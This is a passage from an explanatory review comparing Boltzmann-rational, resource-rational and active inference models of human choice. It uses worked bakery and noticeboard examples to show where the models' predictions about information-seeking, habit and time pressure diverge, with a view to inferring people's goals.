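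Zhi-Xuan and colleagues link their planner to resource rationality because it makes long searches unlikely. By Lieder and Griffiths's definition, it is only partly resource-rational, because it limits the person's computation realistically but doesn't make them use it well. The search budget is random and doesn't depend on the stakes, so someone planning the way to a hospital in an emergency gets the same budget, on average, as someone going to buy bread.

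### Do people use their limits well?

Full resource rationality assumes that the cognitive limits in the model are real and that people have adapted to them well. It is hard to dispute that people have such limits, since nobody could compare every route through a city, but a particular model may include the wrong ones.

Adapting well is a much stronger assumption. Ortega and colleagues point out that deciding how much to think takes thought, and deciding how to decide takes more, which leads to an infinite regress. They avoid it by supposing that people try to maximise utility until they run out of resources at some unpredictable moment, and only appear to have considered the resources that thinking uses. Lieder and Griffiths propose instead that evolution, development and learning have already produced good strategies, which people use without working them out. Those strategies would suit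 the environments that shaped them, and would work well on average rather than every time. Even a resource-rational person will sometimes be too hasty and sometimes overthink, so a few bad decisions do not refute the model.

Assuming that people are well adapted is useful to an observer because it narrows down the mistakes they might make. If people could make any mistake, their behaviour would be compatible with any goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) therefore suggests resource rationality as a constraint for machines that have to learn people's errors and goals together. It also offers explanations of particular biases.

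In Lieder and Griffiths's procedure for building such models, the modeller states the problem a person faces, proposes the mental operations and the resources they use, derives the best strategy, and compares it with behaviour. If the two don't match, the modeller revises the problem or the resource assumptions. In a commentary published with their article, the psychologist Dobromir Rahnev objected that this method tends to turn into a claim that people are in fact resource-rational. Because the method assumes optimality and revises everything else, a good fit cannot show that the assumption was true.

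In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths accept most of Rahnev's criticism. They agree that people are not perfectly resource-rational, and that a successful model shows only that the assumption was useful. They write that the assumption is meant to guide the search through an endless number of possible mental mechanisms, not to prove people rational. Still, Rahnev had reason to worry, because the article's subtitle refers to understanding human cognition "as the optimal use of limited computational resources", which is easy to read as a claim about people.

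The reply works for a psychologist looking for hypotheses to test, but not for an observer inferring goals, because using the model as a likelihood means assuming that people do behave this way.

Another worry is that a modeller who is free to choose the costs could make any behaviour look optimal. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that for any policy, someone can construct an objective that it maximises. In the formula with a default, setting β to 0 and π0 to whatever the person did gives a perfect fit. Knowing the costs doesn't solve the problem if the modeller can still choose the goals, and an observer inferring goals is in much the same position. *Predicting Choice from Information Costs* (2022) shows that when the cost of information is known but the utility function is not, the patterns of choice that are optimal for some utility function come arbitrarily close to any pattern that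 is feasible given that cost.

Lieder and Griffiths answer that modellers must base the limits they assume on evidence, or test them. But they agree with several commentators that there is no settled method for identifying those limits, and the choice often follows the modeller's interests. For example, *More Than Irrational* (2025) models people with imperfect memory and notes that earlier work in this field had largely neglected memory limits.

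The philosopher Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, sees the repeated revisions as a strength. He compares them to the study of gravity after Newton, when astronomers used differences between predicted and observed orbits to discover what the theory had left out. Similarly, a gap between optimal and actual behaviour can reveal an unknown mental limit, and adding that limit to the next model exposes smaller gaps. In a second paper, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) argues that modellers should begin with the most rational model because it is the easiest to prove wrong.

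The history of astronomy also shows how this can fail. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and they found Neptune. They explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet they predicted does not exist. They could tell the two cases apart by looking for each planet. Similarly, a modeller who attributes the walker's choice of route to a shortage of time can check whether the choice changes when the walker has more time.

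## What does active inference assume about people?

Under the Boltzmann formula, someone who only wants bread has no reason to walk past the noticeboard, and in the resource-rational model only a habit would take them there. Under active inference they do have a reason, because finding something out has value in itself, measured in the same units as progress towards a goal.

The theory began as an account of perception. In the nineteenth century Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people unconsciously infer what is in front of them from the signals that reach their senses. In *The phantastic organ* (2026), Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who led the development of active inference, and Thomas Parr trace how this idea grew into a general theory of the brain. People can remove a mismatch between what they predict and what they sense by changing the prediction or by acting to change the sensation.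 Someone who expects to be holding a loaf in ten minutes can make that expectation come true by going to the bakery.

### The generative model

Active inference assumes that people have a generative model, a probabilistic model of how hidden states and their own actions produce what they observe. *Introducing ActiveInference.jl* (Nehrer, Laursen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most common version, which has five parts. In the bakery example, suppose the two market stalls sell fish and fruit.

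| Part | What it contains | For the walker |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each state | The noticeboard always names the stall that is open |
| B | The probability of each next state after each action | Both routes lead to the bakery |
| C | Prior preferences: a probability for each observation, higher for the ones the person wants | Coming away with bread has a high probability |
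| D | Beliefs about the state of the world at the start | Each stall has a 50 per cent chance of being the open one |
| E | Habits: a probability for each course of action before any planning | Neither route is a habit |

A, B and D are standard in any model of planning with hidden states. C takes the place of reward, and E resembles the default policy in information-theoretic bounded rationality. All five are part of the person's own model, which may be wrong about the world. For example, a walker whose D still reflects last week's opening days will make a plan that is sensible for those days rather than this week's.

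### Perception as minimising free energy

Bayes' rule tells a person exactly how to update their beliefs, but the calculation has to add up over every possible state of the world, which is often too many. Active inference therefore assumes that people hold an approximate belief, q(s), and adjust it to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = KL(q(s) || p(s | o)) − ln p(o)

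Here E_q is the average over the belief q, and p(o, s) is the joint probability of observation o and state s under the generative model. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise, which is large when o is improbable under the model. The divergence is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. Once the person has observed o, changing q doesn't affect the surprise, so it can reduce F only by bringing q closer to the exact Bayesian answer, p(s | o).

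Suppose the walker smells fish. The smell has a probability of 80 per cent if the fish stall is open and 20 per cent if it is closed. If the walker still thinks the two stalls are equally likely to be open, F is 0.92. If they jump to 95 per cent for the fish stall, F is 0.79. F is lowest, at 0.69, when they settle on 80 per cent, the probability given by Bayes' rule.

Free energy also splits into complexity minus accuracy:

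F = KL(q(s) || p(s)) − E_q[ln p(o | s)]

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation. At the minimum, the walker's complexity is 0.19 and their accuracy is −0.50. With only two states, the walker can reach the exact answer. In larger problems, the theory usually assumes that people treat different parts of the world, and different moments, as independent, so their beliefs may differ from the exact answer.

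### Choosing a course of action

People cannot minimise the free energy of observations they have not yet made. Active inference assumes that they score each course of action, π, by its expected free energy, G, and prefer low scores:

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − E[KL(Q(s | o, π) || Q(s | π))]

P(π) ∝ E(π) exp(−γG(π))

E[ ] is an average over the observations and states that the person predicts if they follow π, and E(π) is the habit term. (Active inference papers call π a policy, but it is usually a fixed sequence of actions rather than a rule for what to do in each state.) The first part of G is low when the person expects to observe what they prefer. The second part is the epistemic value, which measures how much the person expects an observation to change their belief from Q(s | π) to Q(s | o, π). The larger the expected change, the lower G is. Precision, γ, sets how strongly the choice depends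 on G.

In the bakery example, both routes end with bread, so they differ only in what the walker sees on the way, which can be a notice that the fish stall is open, a notice that the fruit stall is open, or no notice. Suppose the walker's preferences over these are flat, at 1/3 each. The first part of G is then the same for both routes. But reading the noticeboard takes the walker from a 50 per cent belief about which stall is open to certainty, a gain of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, and ln 2 nats make one bit.) With γ = 1 and no habit, the odds in favour of the noticeboard route are exp(ln 2), or two to one, so the walker takes it with probability 2/3. If someone going to the market takes that route 90 per cent of the time, as before, an observer who sees the walker pass the noticeboard gives the market a probability of 57 per cent.

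The value of reading the noticeboard depends on what the walker already believes. If they were 90 per cent sure which stall was open, reading it would be worth 0.33 nats and they would take that route 58 per cent of the time. Once they have read it, reading it again is worth nothing, and the probability falls to 50 per cent. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can learn curiosity as a fixed rule for what to do in each situation, because the value of exploring changes with every discovery.

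Because preferences are probabilities too, the theory implies a rate at which people trade goals against information. Suppose the noticeboard route makes the walker late. If the walker's preferences favour being on time by two to one, lateness counts against that route by ln 2 nats. This exactly offsets the information from the noticeboard, so the two routes are equally likely. If the preferences favour being on time by four to one, the probability of taking the noticeboard route drops to 1/3.

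### Risk and ambiguity

Expected information gain equals the entropy of the observations a person predicts, minus the average entropy of the observations within each state. Substituting this into G gives an equivalent formula:

G(π) = KL(Q(o | π) || P(o | C)) + E[H(P(o | s))]

The first term, risk, is the divergence between the observations the person predicts and those they prefer. The second, ambiguity, is how unpredictable the observations would be even if the person knew the state of the world (H stands for entropy). Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020), in *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, give switching on a light in a dark room as an example of reducing ambiguity.

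On the noticeboard route, the walker predicts each of the two notices with probability 1/2. Measured against flat preferences of 1/3, this gives a risk of 0.41 nats. On the plain route, the walker is certain to see no notice, so the risk is 1.10 nats. Neither route has any ambiguity, so the difference is again ln 2. If the plain route had a broken noticeboard that named one of the stalls at random, its risk would fall to 0.41, but its ambiguity would rise to 0.69. The total would still be 1.10, so the random notice would add no value.

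The prediction in this example also depends on whether the walker's preferences are over hidden states or observations. Da Costa and colleagues mainly define risk over hidden states. If the walker's flat preferences are over states, meaning every combination of route and open stall, the two routes have the same risk. Neither route has any ambiguity, since the absence of a notice is perfectly predictable. The walker then takes the noticeboard route only half the time. The two definitions agree about G only if the preferences over states and observations match. Here they don't, because indifference between states implies preferring no notice to each of the two notices by two to one, which cancels the value of the information. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compares four formulations of G and tries to unify them. An observer who wants to use active inference as a likelihood has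 to choose one.

### Precision and habit

When there is nothing to learn and no habit, the formula for P(π) is the Boltzmann formula, with ln P(o | C) as the reward and γ in place of β. Raising γ to 2 increases the walker's chance of passing the noticeboard from 67 to 80 per cent, the same figure as for curious bakery-goers in the first example. At γ = 0 the walker follows habit alone.

Habit enters the formula in the same way as the default policy did. If the walker's habit favours the plain route by three to one, the noticeboard's two-to-one advantage reduces those odds to three to two, and the walker takes the noticeboard route 40 per cent of the time. In the resource-rational model the figure was 25 per cent, because the bread-buyer had no reason to depart from the habit. *Sophisticated Inference* (2020) uses a fuller version of the formula, which adds the variational free energy of each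 plan. This favours the plans that best explain what the person has observed so far, as if people also worked out what they were doing from the evidence.

In the Boltzmann model, an observer can infer only the product of β and the scale of the rewards from a person's choices. In active inference, an observer could in principle tell γ apart from the strength of a person's preferences by watching how much the person gives up for information. This is because a higher γ makes the person follow both their preferences and their curiosity more consistently, while stronger preferences make curiosity matter less.

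The theory also interprets γ as a person's confidence in their plans. In *Branching Time Active Inference* (2021), γ has its own prior distribution, and low values make choices more random. The paper notes that other researchers have linked γ to dopamine. According to *How light reshapes the mind*, a study of indoor lighting, people in the full theory revise γ as they go, depending on how much evaluating their options changes their beliefs about what to do, but the study itself calculates γ from a fixed formula. Active inference also uses "precision" for how reliable people take their senses to be, which affects their choices indirectly by changing what they believe.

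### What the theory builds in

Active inference treats goals as expectations, which sounds odd because people often want things they don't expect to get. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as an optimism bias, in which a person's model makes preferred sensations more probable than others. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, show how to turn any utility function U into preferences by making P(o | C) proportional to exp(U(o)). They concede that the distinction between preferences and reward is in one sense false, but add that matching a distribution is different from maximising reward.

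To illustrate the difference, suppose a shopper's preferences give bread 80 per cent and a bun 20 per cent. They can buy either a loaf or a sealed bag, which they believe has an 80 per cent chance of containing a loaf and otherwise contains a bun. The loaf has a G of 0.22. The bag has a G of zero, because the shopper's predictions match their preferences exactly and opening the bag will show them what it contains. With γ = 1 they choose the bag 56 per cent of the time, although anyone maximising the corresponding utility would buy the loaf. Favouring the bag makes sense if 80 per cent means that the shopper likes to have bread on four days out of five, but much less sense if it measures how much they like bread today.

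Active inference also assumes that people value information for itself. Sajid and colleagues simulated agents playing FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid of ice with holes in it. When they removed the reward, the active inference agent kept exploring to improve its model, while an agent using Q-learning, a standard method of learning from reward, did not. But a third agent, which learned from reward using Bayesian methods, explored much like the active inference agent. Exploring without reward is therefore weak evidence for active inference in particular.

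In active inference, every nat of information also has the same value, whatever it is about. A walker could learn many things on a street, such as the number plates of the parked cars, and many would be more informative than the noticeboard. Active inference can explain why the walker ignores the number plates only by leaving them out of the walker's generative model. An observer therefore has to know which questions a person has in mind before using the theory to predict what they will look at.

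The third assumption is that people update their beliefs in an approximately Bayesian way, given their own model. Irrational behaviour then comes from mistaken priors or from too much or too little precision. Da Costa and colleagues list simulations that reproduce hallucinations and visual neglect (a failure to notice one side of space) by giving the agent abnormal priors. Friston and Parr review work that attributes a wide range of psychiatric conditions to faulty estimates of precision. A mistaken prior can explain errors that a person keeps repeating better than random slips can.

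Active inference is too flexible to test without a specific generative model. Da Costa and colleagues point out that any theory in which people optimise something can become a theory of minimising surprise, if the modeller takes the optimal values as the person's preferences. They therefore distinguish active inference as a principle from specific hypotheses about how the brain carries it out. The standard version also assumes that people score every available course of action, and it leaves out the effort this takes. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that scoring every option becomes impractical for long plans, and suggest that people drop a plan as soon as it looks bad.

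### Soft, hard and shaped goals

Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) say in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid little attention to how to choose an agent's preferences. The paper distinguishes hard goals, which put nearly all the probability on one state, from soft goals, which spread it out. A soft goal of being at the bakery might give some probability to the next street and less to streets further away. Either kind can also be shaped, so that the preferences change over time and mark out a path, such as being at the corner after two minutes, at the crossing after four and at the bakery after six.

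Torresan and colleagues compared the four combinations in simulations. Agents had to get from the top left to the bottom right of a three-by-three grid, without knowing at first what their moves would do. Ten agents of each kind made 200 attempts each. With hard, shaped goals, all ten succeeded on every attempt from the eighth onwards. With soft, shaped goals, the agents took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Without shaping, both kinds learned more slowly, and their success dropped sharply at around the fiftieth attempt. After that, at least 60 per cent of agents succeeded on most attempts. Among these unshaped agents, those with soft goals did very slightly better than those with hard ones. The unshaped agents also found all six of the shortest paths and learned more about the grid, while the shaped agents mostly kept to one path.

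The grid is tiny and agents unsurprisingly do well when given the route, so the result matters more for goal inference. All four kinds of agent were trying to reach the same corner, but they behaved differently because the researchers had specified that goal differently. Shaping also puts part of the plan into the preferences. An observer who fits shaped preferences to the walker might conclude that the walker wants to be at the noticeboard after two minutes, when the walker just happened to go that way.

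### Does expected free energy follow from the free energy principle?

Supporters of active inference often present curiosity as a consequence of a deeper law, the free energy principle. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, call the principle influential and controversial. According to the principle, if a system stays distinct from its surroundings and maintains a steady state, as a living body does, its behaviour can be read as minimising variational free energy. If the principle also required people to minimise expected free energy, they would have to give information exactly the weight it has in G.

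The usual argument for this is a reductio ad absurdum. Suppose that people minimise free energy but don't expect their future actions to do so. They would then choose actions that don't minimise it, which contradicts the first assumption. So they must expect their future actions to minimise free energy, and because the future is uncertain, they must minimise expected free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, accept most of this argument but deny that G is the free energy of the future. They define that quantity, FEF, by taking the formula for variational free energy and averaging it over future observations:

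FEF(π) = E[ln Q(s | o, π) − ln P(o, s | C)]

G(π) = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P(o, s | C)]

P(o, s | C) is the generative model with the person's preferences built in. The formulas differ only in the first term, which is the belief after the observation in FEF and the belief before it in G. Subtracting one from the other gives

G(π) = FEF(π) − expected information gain

On this account, G includes epistemic value because it is defined that way. Millidge and colleagues also show that FEF is an upper limit on expected surprise, as variational free energy is on present surprise, so minimising it pushes expected surprise down. G is normally a lower limit, so a person can reduce it without reducing expected surprise. When the walker reads the noticeboard, G falls by ln 2, but its first part, the expected surprise, stays the same.

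They go on to argue that minimising FEF would make people avoid information, because one way of splitting it includes information gain as a cost. Whether this happens depends on how the model encodes preferences, as the walker's probability of taking the noticeboard route shows (with γ = 1 and no habit):

| The walker's flat preferences are over | Minimising G | Minimising FEF |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | 2/3 | 1/2 |
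| States | 1/2 | 1/3 |

A walker who minimises the free energy of the future (FEF) is indifferent to the noticeboard if their preferences are over observations, and avoids it only if their preferences are over states. The paper's main claim holds in both cases, because minimising FEF gives the walker no reason to seek out the noticeboard.

Millidge and colleagues propose another quantity, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between everything a person predicts and everything they desire. It becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation arrives, so the same formula covers perception and planning. A person who minimises it seeks information, but is also drawn to unpredictable observations. When preferences are over observations, the quantity reduces to risk without ambiguity, so the walker would like the broken noticeboard as much as the working one.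 This prediction seems a poor description of curiosity, and would be easy to test.

An older defence of G comes from physics. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives expected free energy as an upper limit on the surprise of a system's future state, assuming the system settles into a steady state. Da Costa and colleagues rely on a similar argument, in which the steady state represents the person's preferences. Millidge and colleagues reply that the argument starts from a different kind of free energy, whose use as an objective also needs justifying. A steady state is also a long-run property, so it is hard to see what it implies about a single trip to buy bread.

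More recently, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) try to restore the link by changing the model instead of the objective. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, they add terms called epistemic priors to the generative model. They prove that minimising ordinary variational free energy in this enlarged model is the same as minimising expected free energy plus a complexity cost. They tested this in a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere showing which arm held it. With the epistemic priors, the agent visited the cue and found the reward in all 200 runs. Without them, it never visited the cue and found the reward about half the time.

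The proof shows that planning with G can be written as free energy minimisation, but it doesn't show that the free energy principle requires planning with G. Nuijten and colleagues say they constructed the priors to produce this result, so the information-seeking still comes from terms the modeller adds. The priors also depend on beliefs the agent is still working out, which is unusual for a prior. A follow-up, *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026), adds that proper planning needs a further correction, because variational free energy otherwise rewards random action.

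Millidge and colleagues do not object to using G, and they leave open which quantity, if any, the free energy principle requires. The dispute matters for goal inference because, if G followed from the principle, one nat of information would always count as much as one nat of preference. If it doesn't, the weight on information is another unknown for each person, and could be zero for some people and two for others. Researchers would have to estimate it from choices in which getting information means giving up something else, such as whether the walker still passes the noticeboard when it means being late.

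## When do the three models predict different behaviour?

On most errands, the three models make much the same prediction: people usually take the better route, and do so more reliably when it is much better. To work out which model describes someone, we need to observe choices for which the models' predictions differ, and we can use their formulas to identify those choices.

### Where the formulas coincide

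The Boltzmann formula is the special case of information-theoretic bounded rationality in which the default policy gives every action the same probability. Replacing the action value, Q, with −G, where G is expected free energy, and β with γ turns the formula into active inference's rule for choosing actions. Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) show in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* that G works like a negative action value. The G of an action is its immediate score plus the G of whatever follows, just as Q is the immediate reward plus the value of what follows.

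Any other difference must come from what G contains. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, starts from a reward R and defines preferences by P(o | C) ∝ exp(λR(o)), where λ is how sharply the person prefers better outcomes to worse ones. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, this gives

−γG = γλ × expected reward + γ × expected information gain

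If all actions are equally informative, the last term cancels and leaves the Boltzmann formula with β = γλ. The last term also matters less as λ grows. If a person's preferences become ten times as sharp while their precision γ falls to a tenth, their choices between rewards stay the same, but the bread-buyer's chance of taking the noticeboard route drops from 67 to 52 per cent. The Boltzmann-rational person is therefore a limiting case of active inference, in which preferences are extremely sharp and precision is extremely low.

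"Equally informative" is a stricter condition than it sounds, because seeing how a gamble turns out is also information. When nothing about the present situation is hidden, G becomes the divergence between the outcomes a person predicts and the ones they prefer, which Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, split into two parts:

G = expected surprise of the outcomes − entropy of the outcomes

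The entropy term favours actions with less predictable outcomes. Suppose a shopper likes plain and seeded rolls equally, so the preferred probability of each is 1/2. One bag is labelled "seeded" and another, unlabelled, is equally likely to hold either kind. The labelled bag has a G of 0.69 and the unlabelled one a G of zero, so with γ = 1 the shopper takes the unlabelled bag two-thirds of the time. Under the Boltzmann formula they take it half the time, whatever β is.

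Writing goals as probabilities does not by itself produce a preference for variety. Planning as inference, a method from machine learning, calculates how probable each action is, given that a desired outcome occurs. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (Gottwald and Braun, 2020) compares it with the other approaches on a choice between a certain outcome and a random one. In the earlier example of such a choice, a shopper with 80:20 preferences for bread over a bun chose between a loaf and a sealed bag. With the logarithms of those preferences as rewards and β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives a 57 per cent probability of choosing the loaf. Planning as inference, which averages the preferences themselves instead of their logarithms, gives 54 per cent, and active inference gives 44 per cent.

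### When does active inference maximise reward?

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that the course of action with the lowest G also has the highest expected reward if the person knows the rewards and how actions change the world, updates beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule, and has infinitely sharp preferences. If several courses of action tie for the highest expected reward, the one with the lowest G keeps the future most varied and the observations most informative.

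The standard version of active inference scores fixed sequences of actions, and it is proven to make the best choice only when the person plans a single step ahead. For example, suppose a tram to the bakery stops at random on the east or west side of a square, and the bakery is to the left from the east side and to the right from the west side. The sequences "tram, then left" and "tram, then right" each succeed half the time. If walking gets the person there before closing time on 60 per cent of days, the standard version scores walking higher. But a person who expects to look around when they get off will take the tram, because they can then turn the correct way and always reach the bakery.

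Sophisticated inference, a later version, fixes this by working backwards. It finds the best action in each place the person might end up, then uses those answers to choose the first action. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues prove that, under the same conditions, this finds the best choices over any finite number of steps.

### Does active inference contain expected utility theory?

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice in economics, holds that people choose the option with the highest average utility. Some supporters of active inference regard expected utility theory as a special case of their own. Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, disputes two of their examples, both set in a T-shaped maze where a cue shows which arm holds the reward.

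In the first case, the agent has two moves and cannot leave an arm after entering it. The correct arm gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −1. Kuhn points out that an agent maximising expected utility would check the cue first, because doing so is worth 1 and guessing is worth 0 on average. Supporters of active inference had argued that such an agent would not care about the cue.

In the second example the agent can correct a mistake. Guessing earns either 2 or 0 over the two moves, and checking first always earns 1. An agent that cares only about average reward is indifferent between them, but economists often assume that utility rises more slowly than reward. If utility is the square root of the reward, guessing has an expected utility of about 0.71 and checking has a utility of 1.

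Kuhn also gives an example in which active inference looks worse. A paraglider can try a 1-kilometre mountain with a 60 per cent chance of reaching the top, or a 1.5-kilometre one with a 40 per cent chance. Failure means falling into a chasm. Both options have the same average height and the same entropy, so an active inference agent is indifferent, while a cautious expected-utility maximiser picks the safer mountain. But the comparison is uneven because Kuhn lets utility rise more slowly than height, while the active inference agent's preferences depend on height directly. If both used the same curve, the active inference agent would pick the safer mountain too. Kuhn accepts that the two models match better if preferences can include a personal utility function, but doubts that this suits the philosophy behind active inference.

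The rolls are a better test of whether one theory contains the other. If utility depends only on which roll the shopper gets, a random choice between two equally good rolls is worth as much as either one, so no utility function can make the shopper prefer the unlabelled bag, but active inference can. This difference disappears if utility may also depend on what the shopper learns. Gershman (2019), in *What does the free energy principle tell us about the brain?*, treats seeking information as ordinary decision theory with information as the utility. He also suggests that preferences written as probabilities may be decision theory in another notation. Which theory contains the other therefore depends on what counts as utility, but the answer doesn't change any predictions once the modeller has written down the formula.

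### Two quantities called free energy

Bounded rationality and active inference both use the term "free energy", which makes them look more alike than they are. The term comes from physics, where it means the energy in a system minus the part that disorder makes unusable. Gottwald and Braun distinguish two uses of the term in theories of behaviour.

In bounded rationality, people maximise free energy, which is expected utility minus a penalty for thinking. In active inference, people minimise variational free energy, which is never less than the surprise of what they observe. Someone can be surprised even when unlimited time removes the penalty for thinking, and can think very hard about what to do before seeing exactly what they expected.

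Either quantity can be rewritten in the form of the other, but Gottwald and Braun argue that this does not explain why a person should have a utility function or a limit on thinking. They also question whether perception and action minimise a single quantity. In the standard version of active inference, G depends on beliefs that the person is still adjusting, so the quantity being minimised changes during the calculation. In practice, researchers adjust beliefs to minimise one free energy and actions to minimise another.

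Kuhn tries to connect the two theories by adding an information limit to expected utility. The result matches active inference when nothing is hidden. When something is hidden, the result has no penalty for ambiguity and becomes the free energy of the expected future, under which the walker would like a broken noticeboard as much as a working one. But Kuhn applies the limit to a person's predictions of each action's outcome, while the resource-rational model described earlier applies it to the choice of action. A limit there gives no reason to seek useless information, so Kuhn's result does not apply to that model.

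### Tests that separate the models

Most everyday curiosity does not distinguish between the models. Suppose finding the market stall that is open is worth one unit. A person who guesses gets half a unit on average, and one who reads the noticeboard first gets the whole unit. So any planner who expects to act on the notice will value reading it at half a unit, even without a bonus for curiosity. Gershman makes the same point about active inference in general, that it is not alone in predicting that people seek useful information.

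Wei explains that the bonus can seem essential because the standard version scores fixed sequences, and so plans as if the person would learn nothing on the way. Without the bonus, it would give the noticeboard no value. Wei proves that the bonus lowers the upper limit on how much worse such a planner can do than the best possible one. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that every action yields at least two nats of information, but the noticeboard yields only 0.69. Sophisticated inference already plans to respond to what it finds, so the bonus is added to the information's practical value and can lead the planner away from the goal.

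A useful test therefore needs information that cannot improve any decision, including later ones. The bread-buyer might go to the market tomorrow, so the notice has to be out of date by then. Seeing the notice should also have a drawback, such as a few minutes' delay. The Boltzmann formula predicts that people choose the route with the drawback less than half the time if the two routes are otherwise equal. Active inference predicts that they choose it more than half the time as long as the drawback is below 0.69 nats. It also predicts that they will accept less delay as they become surer which stall is open, whereas people who simply liked noticeboards would accept the same delay however sure they were.

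The two bags of rolls provide a second test. The shopper should choose only once, because someone who buys rolls every day may want a change. Testing whether people keep their options open would be less decisive, since one version of the Boltzmann model already gives a bonus for having choices later. That bonus does not apply to the unlabelled bag, because chance determines the outcome.

Time pressure mainly tests the resource-rational model. Because a single β combines a shortage of time with other limits on thinking, the experimenter should change only the deadline. Suppose the person going to the market has a habit that favours the plain route by three to one. With enough time, they take the noticeboard route 75 per cent of the time. If a deadline halves β, this falls to 50 per cent, and with no time to think it falls to 25 per cent. Without this habit, the corresponding figures are 90,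 75 and 50 per cent. If hurried people choose the worse of two routes more than half the time, the plain Boltzmann formula cannot fit their choices with any value of β.

This result would not rule out active inference, because its habit term has the same effect when γ is low. But active inference doesn't penalise thinking, so the modeller has to add the assumption that γ falls under a deadline. Planning depth is a better test, because having to look further ahead makes a resource-rational person choose worse, as in the maze with the two stars, but doesn't change the Boltzmann formula's predictions.

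The table gives the predictions of the standard version of each model for a choice between two options.

| Test | Boltzmann-rational | Resource-rational | Active inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information that improves a later choice | Seeks it | Seeks it if it is worth the effort | Seeks it |
| Costly information that cannot improve any choice | Chooses it less than half the time | The same, unless a default favours it | Chooses it more than half the time if the cost is low |
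| A certain outcome or a random one of equal value | No preference | No preference, unless there is a default | Prefers the random one |
| Less time to decide | No change, unless the modeller lowers β | Moves towards the default | No change, unless the modeller lowers γ |
| Same action values, but more steps to plan | No change | More mistakes | No extra mistakes from effort, but fixed plans can fail when chance intervenes |
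| A habit that favours the worse option | No effect | Strongest when time is short | Strongest when precision is low |

### Can active inference fit anything?

A result counts against a model only if the modeller cannot adjust the model afterwards to fit it. Gershman finds that the free energy principle has no fixed set of distinctive claims, because researchers change the generative model, the approximations and the proposed brain mechanisms between applications.

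Miłkowski and Litwin (2022), in *Testable or bust*, make a similar complaint about predictive processing, a broader family of theories in which the brain works by reducing errors in its predictions. They are more concerned that the theory fails to rule out false models than that it fails to explain some facts. For instance, supporters said it explained why the brain has separate visual pathways for identifying objects and locating them. When researchers described a third pathway, for social perception, the theory could easily have accommodated that too.

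Part of this flexibility rests on the complete class theorem, a result in statistics. Friston and others have taken it to mean that any behaviour is approximately optimal under some set of prior preferences. Miłkowski and Litwin call this a recipe for an unrestricted modelling tool, and add in a footnote that the theorem may not support that claim. On their reading, the theorem shows that every decision problem has a Bayesian solution that no other rule beats, but not that every behaviour is a plausible Bayesian solution. If a shopper dislikes paying and always buys the more expensive of two identical loaves, no belief about the world makes that optimal. A modeller can make it optimal only by assuming the shopper wants something else.

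The other two models are just as flexible. Bounded rationality can fit any behaviour if the default copies what the person did, and the Boltzmann formula can if the modeller chooses how much people value each option. Suppose someone takes one of two routes 70 per cent of the time. The Boltzmann formula fits this perfectly if β = 1 and the routes have values of ln 0.7 and ln 0.3. Active inference also fits it perfectly if γ = 1 and the person's preferences over where the routes lead are 70:30. Gottwald and Braun argue that utility can explain almost any behaviour unless the theorist adds strict rules of consistency.

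Miłkowski and Litwin agree with Gershman that specific models are testable, and the noticeboard example can serve as a test. Suppose a walker with flat preferences and no habit thinks the two stalls are equally likely to be open, and takes the noticeboard route 67 per cent of the time, which sets γ at 1. With no other parameter to adjust, active inference must predict that the same walker will take that route 58 per cent of the time when 90 per cent sure which stall is open. An experimenter can run this test by controlling what people want and believe, whereas an observer inferring goals has to work out both from the same behaviour.

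## How well does active inference predict what people do?

Researchers have tested active inference mainly with simple games that people play for snacks, money or points. It usually fits people's choices better than the models it is compared with. But those models often leave out the value of information or variety, and some also assume a different way of learning, so it is hard to know which difference explains the better fit.

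The review *Prediction in action* compares active inference with rival theories of planning, decision-making and movement. It lists several predictions as unique to active inference, including that people choose the more informative of two equally useful options. Existing studies are broadly consistent with some of these predictions, but the review calls the support "fragmentary", because most researchers did not design their experiments to tell the theories apart.

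Ordinary decision theory can also explain curiosity. To support active inference in particular, an experiment has to show that people value information and variety in the way the formula for G describes, and that no simpler account explains the same choices.

### Choosing variety

Active inference predicts that a shopper who likes two kinds of roll equally will prefer an unlabelled bag to a labelled one. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues ran a similar test with snacks in *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* (2015). Twenty people fasted for at least three and a half hours and then chose between pairs of lotteries. Each lottery contained one or more snacks, all equally likely to come up. Participants knew that one of their choices, picked at random, would count for real at the end. The researchers left out snacks that a participant strongly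 liked or disliked. In half the trials, the two lotteries had similar average appeal but different numbers of snacks.

If a person likes all the snacks equally, G is lower by ln n for a lottery with n snacks than for a single snack, so with γ = 1 the odds of choosing the lottery are n to one. The person would choose a two-snack lottery over a single snack 67 per cent of the time, and a three-snack lottery 75 per cent. Someone who maximises expected utility would have no preference.

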